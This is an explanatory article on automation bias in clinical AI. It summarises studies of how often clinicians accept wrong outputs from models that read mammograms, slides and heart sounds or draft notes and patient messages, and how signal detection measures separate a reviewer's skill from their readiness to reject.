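# Why people miss errors in AI outputs, and what this means for the review of clinical AI

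## What does it mean to miss a model's error, and how is it measured?

Hospitals and clinics use machine-learning models to mark suspicious areas on scans, estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, and draft letters and visit notes. A clinician usually has to check the output before anyone acts on it. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how well people do this kind of checking, first with pilots and students in flight simulators and later with clinicians.

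*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a case where the check failed. Rebecca Green agreed to let her urologist use an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation, transcribes it and writes it up. After surgery for kidney stones, she read the letter the urologist had sent to her family doctor and found an error. According to the letter, she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms, which might explain some earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter. She could not establish exactly how the claim had got in, but thought the dictation or transcription was the likely source.

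The letter is an output, which means anything a model gives its user, such as a label on a scan, a risk score, a suggested diagnosis or a drafted note. The urologist was the reviewer, the person who must accept, change or reject an output before anyone uses it. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a wider shift in clinical work from making decisions to reviewing outputs, and warns that this relies on reviewers being effective and consistent.

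A reviewer can notice an error and still let it through. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening after an AI-written summary wrongly added type 2 diabetes and heart disease to his medical record. A health service representative said the staff member checking the summary had spotted the mistake but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The patient is affected only by what enters the record, so an error counts as caught only when the reviewer rejects or corrects it.

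Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a right one, which denies the patient the benefit of good advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is an action, usually an unintended one, and is distinct from trust. Trust makes people more inclined to rely on a system, but so does the wish to save time or effort. A doctor who has little trust in an AI scribe may still sign its draft at the end of a long clinic.

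A reviewer who follows a model's wrong advice makes an error of commission, as when software marks a harmless shadow as a tumour and the radiologist orders a biopsy. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) uses the term only for clinicians who already have information that contradicts the advice. A reviewer who fails to act because the model raised no alarm makes an error of omission, as when software leaves a real tumour unmarked and the radiologist moves on to the next scan. A drafted note that leaves out an allergy can also lead to an error of omission, because nothing on the page reminds the doctor to add it.

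These ideas come from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA, studied what happened as cockpit computers took over jobs such as navigation and fault detection, and they named the problem automation bias. *Automation bias*, a paper they wrote with colleagues, defines it as the omission and commission errors that result when people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of vigilantly seeking and processing information. In one set of simulated flights, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the display reported an engine fire that did not exist. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of fire, but almost all of them shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough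 to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

### Comparing people with and without the model

To say that a model caused an error, a researcher has to know what the person would have done without it. The standard experiment therefore measures performance under three conditions: without the model (the unaided baseline), with the model when its output is right, and with the model when its output is wrong. The gap between the baseline and the wrong-output condition is the harm, and the gap between the baseline and the right-output condition is the benefit. The cases ought to be the same, or closely matched. A model may well fail on cases that people find hard too, and then a low score on those cases need not have anything to do with the advice. (Experiments with mammograms, among other clinical material, come in the next section.)

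*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an early and unusually clean experiment. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, following a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions (65%). (The report's discussion gives their accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but the reported averages allow at most 59%.) Excessive faith in the aid does not obviously explain these errors,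 since the students estimated its reliability at about 82% on average and it was actually 94%.

Yet the students with the aid had the better total score, 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. On average, they gained about 11.2 points over the unaided students on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly. They lost 2.3 points on the unannounced events and 3.9 on the false instructions, where the unaided students had no instruction to obey and evidently lost nothing. Anyone who looked only at the total would adopt the aid, perhaps rightly, without knowing that its users missed more than thirteen times as many of the unannounced events as the unaided students did. The total also depends heavily on how often the aid fails. If the students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, their advantage would have disappeared once it failed on about one event in five.

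It is also useful to count the two kinds of error separately because training can affect them differently. In Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, those who had learned about both errors beforehand made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for those given the ordinary instructions. The training made no difference to omission errors.

Many studies of AI advice report how often people agree with the model. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that agreement rates don't distinguish a doctor who relied on the model from one who would have reached the same diagnosis alone. Researchers can address this by recording each person's answer before showing the model's output, then counting how often people switch. For numerical judgements they use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the model's estimate as a share of the gap between that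 estimate and the person's first one. A doctor who first puts a risk at 20%, sees the model's 40% and settles on 35% has a weight of advice of 0.75. Neither measure shows whether people were right to move, so researchers also have to separate the cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong.

### A better eye, or just more rejections

Two rates describe how well a reviewer checks. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. For text, the unit counted may have to be smaller than the whole output, because a note can be right in nineteen sentences and wrong in one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore counts individual statements.

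A hypothetical reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. She catches 30 of the errors (60%) and misses 20. She also rejects 38 of the 950 correct outputs (4%). Of the 932 outputs she accepts, 20 are wrong, so her review lowers the error rate from 5% to 2.1%.

Her overall accuracy gives a very different impression. She made the right decision on 942 of 1,000 outputs, eight fewer than a colleague would have by accepting everything unread.

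The catch rate alone will not do either, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the ability to spot errors from the readiness to reject. It treats each output as raising some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs raise more of it on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the reviewer rejects whatever falls above some threshold. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The *criterion*, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With $H$ for the catch rate and $F$ for the false alarm rate, the formulas are

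$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes roughly 1). For the invented reviewer the two positions are 0.25 and −1.75, so $d'$ is 2.0 and $c$ is 0.75. The positive criterion means that she is reluctant to reject. Here she is beside two other invented reviewers who check the same 1,000 outputs:

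| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ | Errors let through | Good outputs lost | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first reviewer | 60% | 4% | 2.0 | 0.75 | 20 | 38 | 2.1% |
| Same eye, readier to reject | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 | 8 | 152 | 1.0% |
| Better eye | 84% | 4% | 2.7 | 0.4 | 8 | 38 | 0.9% |

The reviewer in the middle row is no better than the first at telling wrong outputs from right ones. He catches more errors because he has lowered his threshold for flagging an output, and he also rejects four times as many correct outputs. A hospital that counted only the errors caught could not distinguish him from the reviewer who is better at telling right from wrong outputs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on AI assistance, that the usual figures for accuracy and agreement do not show whether a system's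 design has shifted its users' threshold.

A lower threshold can still be the right choice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a rule for finding the best threshold. The reviewer should reject an output when its warning signs are at least $\beta$ times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. $\beta$ is the odds that an output is right, multiplied by how much a mistake on a right output matters relative to a mistake on a wrong one. In the example the odds are 950 to 50, or 19 to 1. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, $\beta$ is 19, and the reviewer should reject only on strong evidence. If letting an error through is 19 times as bad as losing a good output, $\beta$ falls to 1, which is the middle reviewer's threshold. The first reviewer's figures imply a $\beta$ of about 4.5. That would suit work in which a missed error is roughly four times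 as bad as a lost output, but it looks too lenient for work such as checking drug doses.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to people who take advice from a model, with every mistake counting the same. When the person and the model are about equally accurate, a neutral threshold works best. Leaning towards acceptance helps when the model is the more accurate of the two, and can hurt when the person is. (The sign of $c$ runs the other way there, so that a negative value means a readiness to accept.)

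These measures require someone to know which outputs are wrong. Experimenters know because they choose or plant the errors. A hospital can similarly place known errors among realistic outputs; these are called seeded errors and are discussed in a later section. The number of errors is usually small, which makes the rates unstable. If a reviewer catches five errors out of five, the catch rate is 100% and the formula gives an infinite $d'$. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of errors, which gives 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

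### The model's confidence and the reviewer's

Many models state a confidence with each answer, which can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Discrimination is how consistently the model is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. For example, two models might each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The first states 80% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help a reviewer decide which answers to check. The second states 99% on each of its 80 right answers and 90% on each of its 20 wrong ones. It is badly calibrated, because none of the answers marked 90% is correct, but a reviewer who knew the pattern could find every error by checking only those answers.

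A drafted letter often has no confidence score, only a tone. Large language models (LLMs), the text-producing models behind tools such as ChatGPT, can hallucinate, which means they produce content that is invented or unsupported by its source. Ibrahim and colleagues note that this content can be written in the same fluent and often confident language as the rest.

The reviewer's confidence needs to be measured separately. The first reviewer in the table catches 60% of errors. If she believes she catches 95%, her confidence in her own checking is poorly calibrated, however good the model's figures are. Her confidence can also fail to discriminate between right and wrong outputs. If she feels as sure about the 20 wrong outputs she accepted as about the 912 right ones, having her recheck the ones she doubted will find no more errors than having her recheck the same number picked at random.

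## How often do clinicians follow a model that misreads a scan, a slide or a heart sound?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists were shown suggestions from a supposed AI system, which the researchers had fixed in advance. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

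Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the system's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced readers rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own grading skill at two out of ten.

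Clinicians scored 80% when the model showed them the right answer and 20% when it showed them a wrong one. Without a score for clinicians working unaided, we can't tell how much of the 60-point gap is harm from the wrong suggestions and how much is help from the right ones.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured readers' performance both without and with AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone, then read the same 60 at least six weeks later with a commercial system from Lunit that outlines suspicious regions and scores them. The researchers did not alter the system's output, but they chose the cases so that it was wrong in nearly half. It had missed 14 cancers and marked something in 14 healthy women. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers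 they picked up) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the system.

When the system showed false marks, the readers' median specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly did not recall, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false finding when working alone. Only two did when the system showed three prompts, all with fairly low scores. The researchers suggest that readers may dismiss false prompts. But the readers also recalled fewer women in both groups of cases, as they would if they had adopted a stricter threshold for recall. Everyone read without the system first, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from that of a second reading.

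Eye-tracking gave some evidence that the readers searched less. On the cancers the system had missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with the system and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that reduced search led to the undetected lesions. That may be right, but the difference in fixation rate is small to account for a 32-point fall.

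Even slightly wrong advice can mislead clinicians. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane's group in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of a model's grades by one category. Radiologists who saw the altered grade first followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they read the mammogram first, they changed a correct reading towards the altered grade in 61 of 180 (34%).

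### A system that stops working

A hospital's AI system can deteriorate in use, for instance after a technical fault or a change in the data it receives. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clinicians would notice such a decline. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors.

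Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Each sound came with two visual displays and a recommendation from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations by hand so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. With those last ten sounds, they also showed the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone badly wrong.

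Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half heard the sound first, recorded an answer and their confidence in it, and then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes reviewers think for themselves. It also gave the researchers a baseline of unaided answers, but only for those 24 people.

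In the first block, participants averaged 81% accuracy with the system's help. The system alone was more accurate, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In the second and third blocks, they were more accurate than the system (60% and 50%) but less accurate than the unaided baseline. By the last block, their accuracy had fallen to 58%. Unaided accuracy did not change significantly across the four blocks.

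The 58% is also a catch rate. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so a participant who was right had rejected the system's advice. They accepted the other 42% of wrong outputs. (Anyone who had worked out what was going on could have scored 100% by reversing every recommendation.)

Schlicker and colleagues expected the participants who answered first to do better. Over the whole experiment the two groups performed about equally well, and in the last block the people who had answered first did worse, with 52% against 65%. The interaction between group and block was statistically significant. Judging by the spread of scores, however, the 12.5-point difference in the last block is only about 1.7 standard errors, which chance could plausibly produce. So the trial gives no support to cognitive forcing in this task, and only weak evidence that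 it backfired. (Other tests of the technique come in a later section.)

Trust fell only slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while participants' confidence in their final answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04. Those who answered before seeing the recommendation also became less confident in their initial answers, even though these were no less accurate than before. This loss of confidence was detectable by the third block, and the loss of trust only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question their own judgement before they questioned the system.

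Only six participants (12.5%) reported the decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable. The other 30 did not, although they had just worked through ten wrong recommendations in a row.

The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue could have played some part, and the researchers could not determine whether the wrong advice or the mismatched pictures mattered more at the end. The stable unaided scores suggest that neither fatigue nor the mismatched pictures fully explains the result, because tired people with mismatched pictures should have done worse on their first answers too. The speed of the collapse is a bigger problem for applying the result to hospitals, because a system that goes from 90% to zero within 40 patients is an extreme case and ought to be easier to notice than a slow or fluctuating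 fault.

### Errors that models make by themselves

Unlike planted errors, which can fall on easy cases, a model's own errors often fall on cases that people also find hard. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to separate the mistakes people made only with the model from those they also made alone.

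Eight French pathologists each examined 115 slides of tissue from the larynx, once alone and once with a model the researchers had developed earlier. They sorted the slides into normal tissue, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia (both precancerous) and invasive carcinoma. At least two weeks separated the two rounds, and the order was random. With the model, the pathologists missed a carcinoma in 35 of 312 readings, and in 19 of those the model had missed it too.

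The pathologists had recognised the carcinoma when working alone in only five of these 19 shared misses, and had missed it in the other 14. The model's failures were all on six difficult slides where, for example, the tissue was cut at an awkward angle or the tumour lay under a normal surface. Eight pathologists read all six slides and caught the carcinoma in 29 of the 48 readings (60%). The model had marked its confidence as low on all six, but the less experienced pathologists still followed it.

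The benefit was large compared with the five misses that the model induced. Unaided, the pathologists recognised 82.7% of carcinomas, which implies about 54 misses in 312 readings. With the model, they missed 35. They would have missed fewer still if they had trusted it more. In 15 readings, three times the number of induced misses, the model correctly indicated carcinoma, usually with high confidence, but the pathologist settled on high-grade dysplasia.

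A study of autism referrals found a more dramatic result, but from far less data. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a tool that underlines sentences in a child's notes that match the diagnostic criteria and then suggests whether the child has autism. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of them still in training, each judged two cases with the tool and two without. When the tool was wrong, none of the trainees' decisions were correct, compared with 67% of those by fully trained clinicians. When it was right, 69% of the trainees' decisions were correct, compared with 56% for fully trained clinicians.

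The trainees' 0% is based on four decisions and the 67% on six. One different answer would have moved the trainees to 25%. All ten decisions came from just two cases, and in one of these the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. The tool suggested that the child did not. Two of the six clinicians who used the tool on this case got it right, as did three of the six who read the notes without it. The other three unaided clinicians missed the stated diagnosis, and the tool could not have caused their errors. Across all the cases, accuracy was 57% with the tool and 67% without, which is not a significant difference.

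### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

A clinician may also get a chance to learn from what happens to patients afterwards. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments that gave this chance to 223 people on an online survey platform. All of them said they worked as doctors, though the researchers had no independent proof.

Each participant decided whether to give an unproven drug to each of 60 patients with a fictitious disease, and learned immediately after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels did not predict who recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 participants, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 participants, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with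 or without it.

| | Patients labelled high | Patients labelled low | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that works: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug that works: effectiveness rating (0–100) | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average participant left about ten more imaginary patients untreated in the group labeled "low" than in the group labeled "high". Going untreated lowered each patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so about five of those ten failed to recover because of the label.

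The second experiment is harder to interpret. Even without any AI, people tend to believe that a useless drug works when most patients get better anyway, a mistake psychologists call an illusion of causality. So only the 20-point gap between the two ratings reflects the label. The effect also does not seem to depend on the label coming from an AI. The same researchers had earlier found it among ordinary internet users, in a version of the experiment that did not describe the classification as AI-based.

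The participants' choices also limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, they treated so many of the "high" patients that on average they saw only about three go untreated, which left little to compare with. To discover that the label was meaningless, they had to compare recoveries among roughly 27 treated "high" patients and 17 treated "low" ones. Recovery rates in groups that small can easily differ by 10 or 15 percentage points by chance. A doctor could sensibly have given some weight to both the label and the outcomes. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the system may have been reasonable when the disease was unknown and participants had no other information, but they still think participants should have noticed from the recovery rates that something was wrong.

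### Where clinicians overruled the model

Clinicians do reject advice, and sometimes they are right to. The pathologists in France corrected all three slides on which the model had called a high-grade dysplasia a carcinoma, although it was highly confident about two of them. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* describes a similar resistance among senior readers of brain scans. In that study, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries) with and without AI marks, some of which were false. Without the marks, inexperienced readers had rated 19 of 30 of the falsely marked cases as unremarkable, and with them only 7 of 30. For very experienced readers the count was 19 of 30 both times. (A later section takes up why experience helps only partly.)

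Experienced people may well find it easier to reject a model's false mark than to find something it has missed. A false mark directs the reader to a particular spot, where they can see the evidence against it. When a tumour has no mark, nothing prompts the reader to keep searching the whole image. The breast screening readers fit this account, with lower sensitivity on unmarked cancers and higher specificity on false marks. But the evidence is thin. The pathology study had only three false carcinoma calls, and even with the AI, the screening readers wrongly recalled most of the healthy women it had flagged.

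Overruling a model is often a mistake, too. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, giving a diagnosis before and after they saw the model's. Their first diagnosis differed from the model's in 499 cases. They switched to the model's diagnosis in 395 of these, and 96% of those final diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104, where only 32% of their final diagnoses were correct. Altogether, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The model's diagnosis had matched the correct first diagnosis in 33 of those 46 cases, so a wrong main diagnosis from the model can explain at most 13 of them.

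Evidence that clinicians can rely too little on AI comes from ordinary breast screening. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, a Stockholm hospital used Lunit's software as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists for about 55,000 women. DOTmed reports that clinicians recalled only 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone, against 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' concern that this behaviour may reduce the benefit of AI in screening. Taib and colleagues used the same company's software and saw readers miss cancers, apparently because they relied on it too much. These findings are compatible because a radiologist can doubt the system's marks and still be reassured when it makes none.

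### From the laboratory to the clinic

These studies differ so much in their errors and baselines that it would be a mistake to average them.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Correct despite wrong advice | Correct unaided on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40, planted | 20% to 46%, depending on experience | Unknown |
| Taib and colleagues, missed cancers | 14 of 60, the system's own | 39% | 71% |
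| Taib and colleagues, false marks | 14 of 60, the system's own | 39% | 21% |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | 10 of 10, planted | 58% | Higher than with the system |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, missed carcinomas | 6 of 39, the model's own | 60% | Unknown |
| Leroy and colleagues | 2 of 8, the tool's own | 40% | 50% on one of the two cases |

The high error rates inflate the number of bad decisions, even if reviewers treat each error just as they would at a lower rate. Pesapane's group acknowledges that its 30% error rate is far above what a deployed system would produce, and presents the result to show that the effect exists, not to estimate how common it is.

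The high error rates in laboratory studies may not raise the chance of missing any particular error, and could lower it. A reviewer who sees a wrong output in every third case has more reason to be suspicious than one who has just seen a thousand good ones. Schlicker and colleagues expect trust to grow with long use of an accurate system. If so, reviewers in a hospital could catch a smaller share of errors than those in the laboratory, though there would be far fewer errors to catch.

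The lack of clinical context probably makes the laboratory task harder. Schlicker's participants had a recorded sound and a line or two about the patient, but no vital signs and nobody to examine. A doctor at the bedside might notice that the patient is breathless and therefore distrust a "normal" heart sound. But the participants worked in a quiet room and could replay each recording as often as they liked, whereas clinics have interruptions and queues. Nobody has measured whether these pressures outweigh the benefit of the extra information at the bedside.

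A model can help overall even if readers do much worse on the cases it gets wrong. As a rough example, suppose that 10,000 women come for screening, 60 of them have cancer and the model misses ten. If readers behave as in the Nottingham experiment, their sensitivity on those ten falls by 32 percentage points, so they miss about three more cancers. The model then only has to raise detection of the other 50 by 6.4 points to make up the loss.

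Large trials suggest that the benefits of AI support can outweigh the harms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews Sweden's MASAI trial, in which about 106,000 women had either AI-supported screening or the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial compared whole screening procedures, so these results do not show how often radiologists caught the system's errors. For tasks like this, Sánchez rates the evidence of harm as much weaker than the evidence of benefit, because the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs.

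*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, while looking longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This change in search may help when the AI's output is right, but it would make radiologists more likely to miss a cancer in the areas they looked at less.

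Benefits can also shrink outside the laboratory. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, gives the example of older computer-aided detection software, which American clinics widely adopted for mammograms. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the benefit everyone had assumed, and he attributes this partly to how radiologists read mammograms alongside the software.

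## How many errors in AI-written notes and messages get past the clinician who signs them?

A radiologist who checks a mark on a mammogram has one claim to accept or reject, but a thorough reviewer of a visit note would have to compare dozens of claims with what the patient said or what the chart contains. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote notes from transcripts of mock GP consultations. The average note had 29 sentences, drawn from 110 sentences of conversation.

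Some errors in text are also much easier to see than others. If a note mentions a symptom the patient never had, the strange sentence may catch the reviewer's attention. A plausible substitution is harder to spot because the sentence can still look sensible. For example, doctors write "MS" for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) and morphine sulphate, and a model may spell out the wrong one. To catch an omission, the reviewer has to remember what the note should have included.

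### How often the drafts are wrong

Asgari's team recruited 50 doctors and had two of them check each note. The doctors marked a note sentence as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a transcript sentence as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. Across 450 notes, they found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

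Omissions were about nine times as common as hallucinations, at 3.8 per note against 0.4. The percentages above differ by a factor of only a little over two because they have different denominators. The doctors classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Hallucinations were more likely to be major (44% against 17%), and Asgari and colleagues conclude that they are more likely to cause harm. That is true of any single error, but there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations, so a patient was more likely to be affected by something the note left out.

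If hallucinations were scattered at random, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would mean that about a third of 29-sentence notes contained at least one.

The rates depended heavily on how the researchers set up the model. They tried 18 configurations with 25 notes each. One of them, which made the model extract a list of facts before writing, produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. The two best produced one or two major hallucinations each. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier estimate of one error and four omissions in the average note written by a person. (The researchers work for Tortus AI, which sells note-writing software.)

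*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) found that only 33% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco were free of errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a two-month pilot of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 volunteer physicians rated a sample of the drafts from their own clinics. The most serious errors they reported included a false statement that a patient had diabetes, a wrong drug dose, and a note that left out a patient's weight loss and fatigue.

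| Study | Documents | Hallucinations | Omissions | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 notes from mock consultations | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 84 hallucinations, 286 omissions |
| Kornblith | 100 emergency summaries | 42% of summaries | 47% of summaries | 3 errors with potential for permanent harm or worse |
| Taylor | 356 scribe notes | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes | 5.3% of notes |

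Taylor's figures are the lowest, perhaps partly because nobody compared the notes with the recordings, so the figures leave out any error the physician missed. The physicians had seen the patient, though, so they could recognise false statements that an outsider would accept. They also had a form with a direct question about whether the draft had left anything out, which doctors signing notes at the end of a clinic do not usually get.

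All three studies used models more than two years old, and current ones may well make fewer errors. Recent studies comparing AI's writing with clinicians' disagree with each other. UW Medicine, the University of Washington's health system, reports that 30 blinded raters scored AI scribes' notes below human notes in every case. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 real hospital stays, in which blinded doctors approved 92% of AI-generated summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of clinicians' summaries. This is good evidence that doctors found the AI's summaries acceptable, but weaker evidence that the summaries were correct, because a doctor can approve a summary without noticing its errors.

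### What clinicians removed from discharge papers, and what they left

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a medRxiv preprint from October 2026, reports a randomised trial that followed drafts through to the signed version. The researchers randomised 153 children being discharged from a paediatric emergency department. In one group the discharge documents came from standard templates, and in the other an LLM running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft for the clinician to review. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

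Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 (82%) of the 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 (27%) of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

With so few errors of each kind, both catch rates are imprecise. The true figure could be anywhere from about 61% to 93% for additions and from 13% to 48% for abbreviations. Even so, the ranges do not overlap, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. (This calculation treats every error as independent, though several may have come from the same draft or the same clinician.)

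Yesil explains the gap by saying that doctors easily spot claims with no support in the chart and skim past false expansions that sound plausible. This explanation fits the numbers, but the trial did not test it. Clinicians may also have noticed some of the wrong expansions and left them because they seemed harmless. The errors reach the record either way, but helping doctors find them would only address the ones they miss. Doctors would need a reason to care about the ones they notice and leave.

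Some evidence suggests that the surviving errors were minor. None of the discrepancies in the final physician-facing records was rated seriously consequential. But the trial was too small to rule out rare serious errors, because finding none in 58 AI-assisted records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

The review clearly helped, since 24 of the 44 errors of these two kinds were gone by the time the clinician signed. But families got no measurable benefit from the AI drafts. The trial's main outcome was how well a family's understanding at follow-up agreed with the record, and the two groups scored almost the same (difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10).

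### Replies to patients' messages

Many American health systems also use LLMs to draft replies to patients' portal messages. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check these drafts in a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 drafts and could edit them before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

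Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four erroneous drafts. One misspelled the name of a drug, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses when a child had the typical symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days.

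At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. Only five caught the ketoacidosis. On average, physicians missed the errors in about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one fixed all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

Clinicians in the paediatric trial removed most of the invented details, but none of the four errors here was of that kind. The main fault in the two most dangerous drafts was a missing warning to go to hospital, in an otherwise polite answer. To notice this, the physician had to read the patient's message and work out the right answer independently, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save.

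The study can't show how much of the failure was due to the AI. All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so there was no comparison group writing without them, and some of the physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even when writing their own reply. The patients were also fictitious. A family doctor who knew the child might have been more worried and caught the error, or might have had many other messages to answer and missed it.

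### When there is no record to check against

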